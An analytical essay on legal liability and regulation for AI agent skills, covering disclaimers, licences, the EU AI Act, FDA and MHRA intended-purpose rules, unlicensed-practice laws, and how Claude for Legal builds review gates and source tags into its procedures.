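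There are good objections to the chart analogy. A chart gives every pilot the same information, whereas an agent has to interpret a skill, and the results vary between systems that the author can't easily test. Jeppesen also sold its charts to a small group of trained users for a single purpose. And much of a skill is opinion. Holding a lawyer liable without fault for publishing a view of which clauses are risky, simply because a machine might apply it, would burden speech that the law protects in a book.

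Looking at what each part of a procedure does makes more sense than classifying every skill the same way. The chart is the better comparison where an agent carries out an instruction directly, by setting a dose, deleting files or operating equipment. The rules on negligent advice fit better where the output is a report for a person to consider, as with the NDA skill. A Florida federal court drew a comparable line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025, letting product claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app but not over the ideas and expressions within it. That early ruling decided whether the case could continue, not whether the company was liable.

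The choice may matter less than it seems for the owner abroad, because American product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property, not purely financial losses. It would not cover a partner's unpaid debts even if a court called the skill a product.

### Licences, vendors' terms and review clauses

Many skills have a licence, and its standard wording is the only legal protection many authors have. The Apache 2.0 licence supplies the work "as is", without warranties, and makes the recipient solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. It then excludes contributors' liability for damages, including for negligence, except where the law requires otherwise, as with deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

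The warranty clause prevents the recipient from claiming that the author promised the skill would work. The liability clause is meant to prevent a damages claim even if the author was careless. Courts generally accept the warranty clause more readily, particularly when the skill is free.

The liability clause excludes claims by "You", which the licence defines as a person or organisation exercising the permissions it grants. That covers an adopter who copies the skill, but usually not an employee who receives the finished report or a customer who acts on it. The licence also doesn't specify a governing law, so an American author can't assume American rules apply to a reader elsewhere. LG München I applied German law to Google because the statements had taken effect in Germany.

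AI companies have a contract with the account holder, so their terms have a firmer basis than a sentence in a SKILL.md file. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, users must not treat output as their only source of factual information. Such a contract protects the company that wrote it, but a skill author who is not a party to it cannot normally rely on it, and neither can an adopter whose customers use a chatbot without an account.

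If a clause requires professional review, a court may find that relying on the output without one was unreasonable, which would defeat a claim for negligent misstatement. In countries that divide losses according to fault, a user who ignored the clause may recover less. American drug law gives manufacturers stronger protection, because they can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug.

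That rule works because a patient can't obtain a prescription drug without going through a doctor, whereas anyone can use a public skill directly. A review clause is more convincing in a product sold to law firms than in one promoted as a way to avoid paying a lawyer. It is also weaker when the procedure contradicts it, as in the NDA skills described earlier.

### What wording cannot exclude

In Britain, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive lets consumers challenge standard terms that create a significant imbalance against them. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes exclusions of liability for death and injury. These rules mostly protect consumers, so they often would not cover the owner abroad, who runs a business, although some countries also review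 standard terms between businesses.

German courts generally reject standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence, so a broad "as is" clause may be invalid there. But German law also makes someone who gives a gift liable only for intent and gross negligence, and many lawyers apply the same rule to free software. An unpaid author whose disclaimer is invalid could therefore still owe no damages for an ordinary mistake in a free skill.

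The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is much stricter with commercial suppliers. It counts software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and prevents them from limiting or excluding that liability by contract when someone is injured. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive where they can.

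Warnings still play a limited role. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers its labelling and instructions, along with its reasonably foreseeable use. But according to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. "Output may contain errors" amounts to such a list because it covers every possible error. A specific limit, such as "for adults only" on a dosing procedure, does more to shape what people are entitled to expect. It would still not excuse a manufacturer who could foresee that people would use the procedure for children and did nothing else to prevent it.

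The directive probably won't cover most free skills, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software loses the exemption if the supplier charges for it, and generally also if the supplier asks for personal data in return. The exemption probably covers an author who posts a folder under an open-source licence and asks for nothing, but not a vendor who includes the same folder in a paid service.

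It is also uncertain whether a SKILL.md file is software, and no court has yet had to decide. According to the recitals, information is not a product, and the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books, or the mere source code of software. An author could argue that the file is information written in English, while an injured person could answer that it works like software because it controls what an AI system does.

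Even if a commercial skill counted as software, its supplier would not be liable for every loss. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a person injured by a wrong dose could claim, but the owner who signed a bad partnership agreement could not. The AI Act and the rules on medical devices impose separate duties, which depend partly on the purpose the supplier declares for the skill.

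### Who is claiming

One skill can lead to claims by three kinds of people, and the same sentence has a different effect on each.

| Claimant | What can help the author | What weakens the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter, who installed the skill | The licence, the disclaimer and any scope statement in the file | Unfair terms, gross negligence, or a description that invited the use |
| User, who only saw the output | A warning or scope statement that the agent repeated | A report that looked complete and carried no limits |
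| Third party, whom the output affected | Evidence that readers did not believe a false statement, or that someone else caused the harm | The third party never saw or accepted any terms |

The owner abroad is both adopter and user, which helps the author because the owner downloaded the folder and could have read the disclaimer, even if the agent never mentioned it. An employee who asks a company assistant for a contract report may not know that a skill exists. For that employee, the disclaimer in the file is close to irrelevant, and a claim against the company that chose the skill is more realistic than one against its author.

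Third parties are the hardest for authors to bind with a disclaimer. Suppose a clinic installs a skill that calculates doses, and a patient is hurt. The patient never agreed to the licence, so it does not stop them from suing. The author might still win on grounds that don't depend on the words "as is", such as that the clinic changed the instructions, a nurse ignored an obvious error, or the law imposed no duty on an unpaid stranger.

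If the clinic pays the patient and then tries to recover the money from the author, the licence's exclusion may apply to the clinic because it is an adopter. Apache 2.0 also lets those who redistribute a skill offer their own customers a warranty, but only on their own behalf, and they must cover any liability that the warranty creates for the original contributors.

The new directive also treats the two relationships separately. If a manufacturer builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product, the injured person can claim against the manufacturer but not the software's author. If a very small or small company supplies a commercial component, the product's manufacturer can agree by contract not to recover its losses from that company. This agreement does not affect the injured person's claim.

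## When do regulators accept an author's statement of intended use?

Under *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain*, guidance from the MHRA, the country's medicines and medical devices regulator, a heat pad is an ordinary household product unless its maker claims that it relieves pain, in which case it is a medical device. Under many rules, the supplier similarly declares what a product is for, and the declared purpose determines which duties apply. A supplier could abuse such a rule by declaring a harmless purpose and selling the product for another, so regulators also look at how the product works and how the supplier promotes it. They seldom accept a disclaimer that contradicts either.

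These statements can matter before anyone has suffered a loss, whereas the disclaimers in the damages cases mattered only afterwards.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties, apart from outright bans, for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose. Article 3, quoted in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation specify that use. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it, according to the definition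 reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*.

An author therefore can't rely on the purpose stated in the instructions while advertising a different one. For a skill, the description is an obvious place to look for the advertised purpose. If an author follows the advice to be "pushy" and adds CVs to the list of things a document-ranking skill can rank, they have arguably declared a hiring purpose.

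The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The second part describes skills well, since an agent may open one for a task it doesn't suit. But foreseeable misuse does not in itself make a system high-risk. It matters mainly for systems already in that category, whose providers must assess the risks of such misuse and cover them in the instructions. The author of an ordinary contract checklist has no such duty under the Act.

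### From ranking bids to ranking job applicants

Suppose an author publishes a free skill that scores suppliers' bids against a list of criteria and ranks them. An employer in the EU loads it into a general-purpose agent and uses it to rank job applicants. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the relevant rule as amended in July 2026, which would apply in four steps:

1. The agent was not high-risk when the AI company released it, and ranking bids did not make it so.
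2. The employer gives the agent a new purpose. Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some narrow tasks, such as putting CVs into a standard layout, but never systems that profile people, which ranking applicants almost certainly does.
3. Because the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the employer becomes its provider. The employer then has to manage its risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements.
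4. The AI company is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must give the employer documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

(Someone can also become a provider by putting their own name on an existing high-risk system, or by substantially modifying one that remains high-risk.)

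The exception in step 4 gives a statement of intended use considerable legal force. If the AI company includes one clear sentence, it doesn't have to tell the employer where the system fails, just when the employer has become responsible for finding out. The exception exists for a good reason, since without it anyone who released a general tool would have to support every risky use that customers invented, and small companies might stop releasing such tools. But it also moves the checking to the adopter and makes that checking harder.

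None of these duties binds the employer yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the deadlines for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, are later and run into 2028. Employers still have to obey existing law on discrimination and personal data.

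Article 25 would give nobody new duties in the running example, even inside the EU. The small-business owner changed the NDA checklist's purpose, in the everyday sense, by using it on a partnership agreement, but a business reviewing its own contract is not on the high-risk list. If an arbitrator used the same skill to help interpret a disputed contract, the system could be high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that assists courts and some arbitration in this way. The category depends on the use, even though a bad result might harm the owner as much as the parties to an arbitration.

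### Is a skill an AI system?

Article 25 applies to AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A SKILL.md file is text that a model reads, and it does no inferring itself. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that even a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as an AI system. A skill on its own includes neither a model nor an interface.

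On the other hand, the skill may be the only part of the setup that concerns hiring. Article 25 covers any "other third-party" who modifies a system's intended purpose, and an author who publishes instructions for screening applicants has supplied the new purpose. If authors of such skills were never responsible, a company could split a hiring product into a harmless agent and a text file, and leave its customers with the provider's duties.

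A bare file is probably best treated as an input or a component, and the adopter who loads it into an agent for hiring as the creator of the high-risk system, because nothing changes purpose until then. A vendor that sells an agent with the skill already loaded, under a name such as "Hiring Assistant", should be treated differently because the customer receives a complete system. A shared prompt that its author has set up as a public chatbot falls somewhere between the two. No court appears to have ruled on any of these cases.

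*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. An agent with fifty skills installed, for example, may be used for a different purpose every hour.

Two other rules favour people who write bare files. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems normally need a written agreement with the provider about the information and help they will give, but Article 25 exempts people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. A vendor who builds an open-source skill into a hiring product therefore can't demand an explanation of its limits. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the second rule, under which someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model by using about a third as much computing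 power as the original training took. Writing a skill involves no training, so this rule doesn't apply to it.

### Blood pressure on a fitness band

Medical-device regulators have much more experience with declared purposes. In the United States, a product is generally a device if its supplier intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this by "objective intent", which can be shown by the supplier's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances of its distribution.

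The FDA applied this test to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands. The company's Blood Pressure Insights feature used readings taken during sleep to estimate the wearer's blood pressure each morning. WHOOP had not sought the agency's authorization, and argued that the feature was meant for wellness, not diagnosis.

The FDA rejected that argument in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July. It quoted WHOOP's website, which promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and pointed to the display, a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones indicating a target range. The agency had also cleared other blood pressure products as medical devices even though their labels did not mention high or low blood pressure as conditions. It considered WHOOP's disclaimers too weak to outweigh the design, and added that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

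The FDA was concerned that a falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure, which often has no symptoms, and delay treatment, though it did not claim to have found such a case. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, WHOOP argued that it had trained the feature on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and validated the results against clinical readings, and that the FDA had not questioned its accuracy. Both sides could be right, because an accurate feature can still need authorization.

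WHOOP kept the feature, and the FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) gives two reasons: WHOOP had changed the product and its labelling, and the agency had updated its policy in January. The letter covers only the modified product and doesn't describe the changes, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

The FDA's *General Wellness* policy (2026) lets a non-invasive wearable estimate blood pressure without being regulated as a medical device if the supplier intends the result solely for wellness. A wellness label isn't enough if the product's advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases, claim medical-grade accuracy or guide treatment. The product also can't display values that mimic clinical ones unless someone has validated them, for instance through the manufacturer's own tests.

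Two of the FDA's illustrative examples show that a disclaimer can settle a product's purpose under the policy but can't make the product safer. One is a wearable that measures electrolytes, lactate and haemoglobin in elite athletes, labelled for exercise only and with a disclaimer against diagnosing any condition. The FDA accepts it, provided the values are validated, because the marketing and design fit the disclaimer. The other estimates blood glucose for people interested in nutrition and is explicitly not for people with diabetes or pre-diabetes. The FDA accepts this as a wellness claim too, but the product still falls outside the policy because its tiny needles pierce the skin.

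The WHOOP letter clearly shows a regulator disregarding a disclaimer, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting rule. In 2025 the FDA regarded blood pressure readings as inherently diagnostic, so the wording of a disclaimer could make little difference. Six months later it accepted that the same kind of reading could have a wellness purpose. Even then, the FDA notes that being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. A user can learn which rules apply from a regulator's acceptance of a stated use, but little about whether to trust a particular reading.

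### "Not for diagnosis" in Britain

British law defines a device's intended purpose by the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional materials. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes earlier MHRA guidance under which the disclaimer "this product is not a medical device" is unacceptable if medical claims are made or implied elsewhere.

In July 2026 the agency applied the same principle to AI tools that listen to consultations and write notes. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) rejects "this product is not for diagnosis" where a website, sales presentation or advertisement implies the opposite. It ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction, behind safer design and other protective measures. (The guidance opens with a disclaimer of its own, in which the MHRA accepts no liability for loss caused by relying on it.)

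Three of its invented examples separate the effects of marketing and design:

| Product | What the manufacturer claims | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to edit | Help with paperwork | No |
| Does exactly the same | That it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Summarises, with optional "insights" suggesting diagnoses or treatments | Help with paperwork, with disclaimers against clinical use | Yes |

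A medical claim alone turns the second product into a device. The third product's disclaimers fail because the manufacturer built and promoted a feature to suggest diagnoses.

The third example would be easy to recreate in a skill. An author might write "not for diagnosis" at the top of a skill for tidying clinic notes but include an output template with a line for "most likely condition", which the agent would fill in every time.

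Under the MHRA's guidance, as under the AI Act, the company that supplies the complete tool seems a more natural target for regulation than the author of a medical skill, which is a text file. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA considered general-purpose language models unlikely to qualify as devices if their developers made no medical claims, but thought that models "adapted, modified or directed toward" medical purposes probably would. A medical skill directs a general model in this way. However, under the MHRA's guidance on borderline products, the medical purpose belongs to the finished product, and components don't normally count as devices.

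A vague statement of purpose is risky for someone who does make a device. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) describes a poorly defined purpose as a potential serious failure to meet the requirements, for instance because users don't get the information they need to use the software safely.

Some people want regulators to give even more weight to what a product does. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 workshop on language-model products, where delegates from industry, healthcare and other fields felt that actual functionality and risk should ultimately be the deciding factors. They considered "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient when a model gives definite conclusions such as "You have this disease". They were less concerned about "You may have this disease", which leaves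 the decision to the user. That distinction seems weak, because a worried reader may treat both sentences as a diagnosis, and a developer could switch from the first wording to the second without making the model more accurate. The workshop's conclusions are not MHRA policy.

The regulators differ most in what they make of customers who use a product in unexpected ways:

| Rule | Evidence of purpose beyond the label | When customers use it differently |
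|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Instructions, sales material and statements, technical documentation | A customer whose new purpose makes the system high-risk becomes its provider |
| FDA | Statements, design, circumstances of distribution | Actual use can support a finding about the supplier's intent |
| MHRA | Instructions, websites, sales presentations, features as presented to users | Misuse does not in itself create a new purpose, but suppliers should design against foreseeable misuse |

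### Advice that needs a licence

Many contract skills include the line "this is not legal advice" partly because American states restrict law, medicine and other professions to people with a licence. The details vary, but whether someone needs a licence usually depends on what they did for a client, whatever they called it. Publishing a general guide to contracts is normally allowed, but reading a particular person's contract and telling them whether to sign is much closer to practising law. The owner's agent did roughly that. The skill's author wrote only the general instructions, so the author is more like the publisher of a guide than the agent's operator is.

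Texas is unusual in letting a disclaimer settle the question. In January 1999, a federal court there held that a program for drafting wills, leases and similar documents amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the legislature changed the definition so that books, forms and software no longer count as practising law if they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. An appeals court then set the ruling aside. The rule requires the product itself to carry the statement, so an author who puts it in a file that users never see could have trouble relying on it.

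The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approaches the question through advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not retained attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled, and in January 2025 the commissioners voted 5-0 to approve a final order requiring it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The FTC told people who commented on the proposed order that the ban on unsupported claims covers any professional service, so it would also apply if DoNotPay advertised an automated accountant.

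The FTC's order against DoNotPay treats a performance claim as something to be tested, whereas a general disclaimer requires no testing. A company that sold the skills.sh contract skill by promising that it replaces manual review would need evidence for that promise, and "consult a lawyer" in smaller type would be a poor substitute. But the order binds only DoNotPay, and the FTC mainly regulates business conduct, so it is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist who shares a free checklist.

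New York's Senate Bill S7263, introduced in April 2025, would make companies liable for certain chatbot answers that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave them. Under the original text, companies could not avoid that liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees too if the violation was wilful. Yolin (2026) writes in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that the original bill covered businesses that own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not third-party developers that only license the underlying technology to them. It would therefore probably have covered an adopter who put a skill in a public chatbot, but not the author who posted the skill.

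The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (April 2026) that the bill would make companies strictly liable even when their AI disclosed that it was AI. It proposed covering only systems that claim or imply that they are licensed professionals. The objection is fair if the harm comes from deception, because a user who knows that no doctor is involved has not been deceived about that. It is less convincing if the harm comes from bad advice, because someone who knows they are talking to a machine can still follow its advice and stop taking their medicine.

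The Senate amended the bill in May. The text published by the New York State Senate keeps the rule that notice doesn't remove liability, but it refers to "impersonation" and protects an operator when a user intentionally bypasses the terms of service or the safeguards. The bill is not law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and it will lapse when the two-year session ends in late December unless both chambers pass it first.

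A stricter Illinois law, in force since August 2025, prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Self-help materials are exempt only if they do not claim to offer therapy, so the supplier's description of the product has legal consequences here too.

### When design, marketing and use agree

Across these rules, regulators give a stated use the most weight when the product's design, marketing and actual use all match it. The exercise wearable passes because nothing about it contradicts the label. WHOOP's original feature failed because none of the three matched its stated use.

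A New York law on chatbots and minors makes a chatbot's design an explicit condition of exemption. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts chatbots offered solely for certain purposes, such as customer service. But according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a customer-service bot keeps its exemption only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". An operator can't meet this condition by labelling a chatbot "customer service only" if it will also discuss other topics.

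The main objection to looking beyond the label is that it holds authors responsible for how other people use their work. WHOOP did not ask anyone to monitor hypertension, yet the FDA counted it against the company that people did. Skill authors have even less control, since they choose neither the users nor the model. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that the behaviour of products built on language models can shift significantly because of the model alone. An update that the author knew nothing about could therefore take a skill outside its stated purpose. Strict limits may also backfire. Delegates at the MHRA workshop worried that if regulated health tools refused too many questions, patients would turn to general chatbots without such limits.

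Most of these rules hold suppliers responsible for what they built, promoted or could reasonably foresee, and move responsibility away from them when someone else makes the decisive choice. Article 25 moves it to the employer who uses a bid-scoring skill to rank applicants. British device rules, which predate Article 25, require a company that combines approved devices in a pack to meet the full requirements itself if the pack's purpose is incompatible with the one the devices' makers stated. The amended New York bill excuses operators whose users deliberately defeat the safeguards. Even the FDA won't infer that the maker of a lawfully marketed device intends a new use solely because the maker knows that healthcare providers use it that way.

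Some authors can still be expected to foresee more than others. WHOOP has customer accounts and can find out how people use its bands, while someone who posts a folder may never hear from a single user. That person can fairly be expected to foresee the uses their own description invites, but not every reuse. The bid-ranking skill's author had little reason to think of job applicants, whereas the NDA skill's description invited what the owner did.

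## How can a stated limit be built into the procedure itself?

An author can build a stated limit into a procedure by turning it into a step. A user has to notice a sentence like "for US NDAs only". If the author instead instructs the agent to find the governing-law clause first and stop when it names another country, the limit can work even for a user who never opens the file.

The most detailed public example is Claude for Legal, a set of twelve plugins for different areas of legal practice. Anthropic announced them on 12 May 2026 in *Claude per il settore legale*. The wording discussed below comes from public copies of the repository, so Anthropic's current files may differ in places.

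### Informing, preventing and reassigning

The README that introduces Anthropic's repository describes every output as a draft for attorney review, makes the attorney responsible for the legal positions in the finished work, and lists safeguards. Some of these statements and safeguards inform the reader about a particular output, some stop the work until someone meets a condition, and some reassign responsibility for the result.

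| Sentence or mechanism | Effect | What it gives the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Every output is a draft for attorney review | Reassigns | The same notice on good and bad outputs |
| The attorney is responsible for the legal positions taken | Reassigns | Nothing about the output |
| Citations from the model's memory carry a "verify" tag | Informs | A list of citations to look up first |
| A note appears above the output if no research tool was connected | Informs | A reason to check every source in that document |
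| The output states its assumptions about jurisdiction | Informs | A fact to compare with the contract |
| The agent asks for confirmation before anyone files, sends or relies on the work | Prevents, and partly reassigns | A chance to stop |

Tags on individual statements are more useful than a general disclaimer because they vary with the content. Anthropic's *demand-draft*, a skill for writing letters that demand payment or some other action, labels each citation with its source: a named research tool, a web search, the model's memory or the user. If a search finds too little, the agent has to report that and ask before filling the gap from a weaker source. An untagged statement can still be wrong, and Anthropic's *legal-clinic*, a plugin for law students and their supervisors, advises them to "trust the flags more than the absence of flags".

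The gates vary in strength. In Anthropic's *nda-review*, the agent asks users who are not lawyers, before they sign, whether they have reviewed the NDA with an attorney. If they haven't, it writes a one-page brief for them to take to an attorney, including three questions to ask. It must not continue without an explicit yes. This is a real hand-off, but a user who has never spoken to an attorney can still type "yes" and continue, leaving a false statement in the conversation that someone could later hold against them.

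Some gates are only notices, such as the "send gate" in *demand-draft*, which is a closing note not to send the letter unreviewed. The same skill has a stronger gate before drafting begins, a seven-item checklist covering matters such as confidential legal advice and accidental admissions. The agent has to stop if the user doesn't engage with the checklist.

Even the stronger gates are mostly instructions to a model. According to Anthropic's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for people editing the repository, most of the plugins ship with an empty hooks file. A hook is a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a set point, such as before the agent uses a tool, so it could block an email even if the model had decided to send it. Without a hook, the gate depends on the model following its instructions. The repository's five templates for hosted agents have firmer limits. The coordinating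 agent gets only local tools, and only specific helper agents can write files or reach outside systems, so an agent without outside access can't send a letter by mistake.

The README's promise of attorney review also needs qualifying, because a green result in *nda-review* sends the NDA to signature without a lawyer reading it. Anthropic's earlier NDA skill did the same, but the newer one allows a green result only if an attorney has already reviewed the company's positions on NDA terms. Having the lawyer review the rules once instead of reading every contract is a sensible way to save time on routine documents. But it makes the scope check more important, because the lawyer approved those rules for a particular kind of contract.

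### What skills-qa looks for

Claude for Legal also includes Anthropic's *skills-qa*, a skill that has an agent read another skill's files and grade them on thirteen design points and three legal failure modes. In one of its examples, which closely matches the case of the owner abroad, someone applies a skill for standard NDAs to a strategic partnership agreement. Five of the tests are especially relevant to stated limits.

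The reviewer asks whether the output format itself returns the decision to the lawyer, "rather than just a disclaimer appended at the end". A skill loses marks if it calls for attorney review but presents a single finished conclusion. The memo template in *legal-clinic* instead leaves the student's analysis and conclusion blank, so nobody is likely to mistake the draft for a completed memo.

A skill should have a section on what it does not do, written as design intent rather than as a disclaimer. "Does not provide legal advice" gives an agent little to act on. A more useful exclusion, from the list in *nda-review*, is that the skill does not decide the yellow items but raises them for a person to decide.

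A skill's author has to list the documents it covers and also define what happens when someone supplies a different one. If information is missing, the agent may ask for it, stop and explain, or continue with clearly labelled assumptions, but it must not continue silently. In *nda-review*, a document that goes beyond confidentiality, for instance by granting a licence, automatically gets at least a yellow result and a fixed message referring it to an attorney. This rule would probably have caught the partnership agreement. For foreign law, the agent only has to warn that its result may not apply.

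**Dates on bundled law.** A skill can contain a copy of a regulation that has since changed. Skills-qa therefore looks for four header fields:

- `last_verified`, the date of the last check
- `freshness_window`, how long that check remains good
- `freshness_category`, the kind of material
- `verified_against`, the source used for the check

The README adds that the software warns the user when the window has passed. The window is a scope statement about time that software can test by comparing dates.

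However, the grading gives an author who can't keep bundled law current a reason to leave out its date. An expired date counts as a "material concern", the more serious grade, while a missing date counts only as "some concern". Treating a missing date at least as severely as an expired one would fix this.

The reviewer also checks whether the output makes it easy for a lawyer to approve the agent's answer without exercising any judgement. A skill that ignores this risk can't be graded "Ready", the top grade. The risk is hard to judge from the files alone because it depends on what lawyers do with the output.

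Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* (May 2026), a deployment guide, suggests measuring how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft without a meaningful rewrite. A high figure could mean that the drafts are good or that lawyers are approving them without checking. A firm could tell the difference by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the lawyers catch.

Skills-qa doesn't check whether the legal content is correct, and "Ready" does not guarantee performance, so Anthropic recommends a separate pilot with real inputs. According to the README, the review "rejects anything that fails", but the skill's own text lets a user accept material concerns and install anyway. Only signs of malicious content, such as an attempt to steal passwords, lead to a refusal that the user can't override.

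### Is there evidence that the safeguards work?

No published study appears to have tested whether these safeguards reduce errors. In November 2026, Tessl's registry of agent skills showed "No eval scenarios have been run" beside nearly every skill listed on its *claude-for-legal* page.

User reports are positive but don't measure errors. LLRX's *Claude Legal Is Here, and It’s Worth a Closer Look* (2026) calls the earlier legal plugin's output "incredibly impressive". LLRX's *I Tested Claude for Word on Some Classic Litigator Tasks* (2026) covers a related add-in for Microsoft Word. In four tests, the add-in seemed to need less supervision than Claude on the web for work such as checking citations. The reviewer attributes this partly to its narrower design, which has no access to the open web. That fits the idea of limiting an agent's tools, but it is one person's experience. Anthropic's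 deployment guide reports that the company's lawyers now spend thirty minutes on a privacy assessment that used to take two hours.

The closest measured evidence comes from *Parthenon Law* (2026), which audited 1,251 runs of GPT-5.5 doing legal tasks in the Codex harness. The agent met about 80% of the scoring criteria. Many failures involved facts, figures or rule conditions that were in the files but missing from the final document, because the harness did not check that everything required was present before release.

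Parthenon, a different harness, adds such controls, and total errors fell for every model tested. Across the four models with a direct comparison, errors from missing facts fell by 26% to 43%, and errors in using legal rules fell by 33% to 60%. This is encouraging for checks built into a procedure, but the comparison is between whole harnesses, so the controls may not account for all of the improvement. The controls also check the agent's work against its task, which would not reveal that the task called for a different checklist.

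### Do sources and explanations make people check?

A tag or a quoted clause helps only if people use it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right on half of the questions, and its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

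| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to agree with either. When people had both sources and explanations, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they had neither. Most contract reports contain explanations, so source links alone may not stop readers from accepting a bad report.

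Even in the best condition, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong without help, so the rate could be lower on subjects people know. When answers included sources, people clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. Sources also made people more confident in Theta's wrong answers. For answers without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

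People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the effect. Still, the result is a reason to put evidence next to each finding. An owner who reads "Document type: NDA" beside the quoted title "Partnership Agreement" can spot the contradiction without legal training.

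The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they drew on legal databases. Newer versions may do better. Still, a tag naming a database shows only where a citation came from, not whether the citation supports the point.

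*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that helps explain the mixed results. An explanation stops people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. A quoted clause does this better than a paragraph of fluent reasoning, because the reader can compare it with the contract in seconds.

### Forcing people to pause

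An author can also make checking harder to skip. A cognitive forcing function interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer, for instance by making them commit to their own judgement first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In earlier work it describes, making people consider why an AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective interventions the most frustrating.

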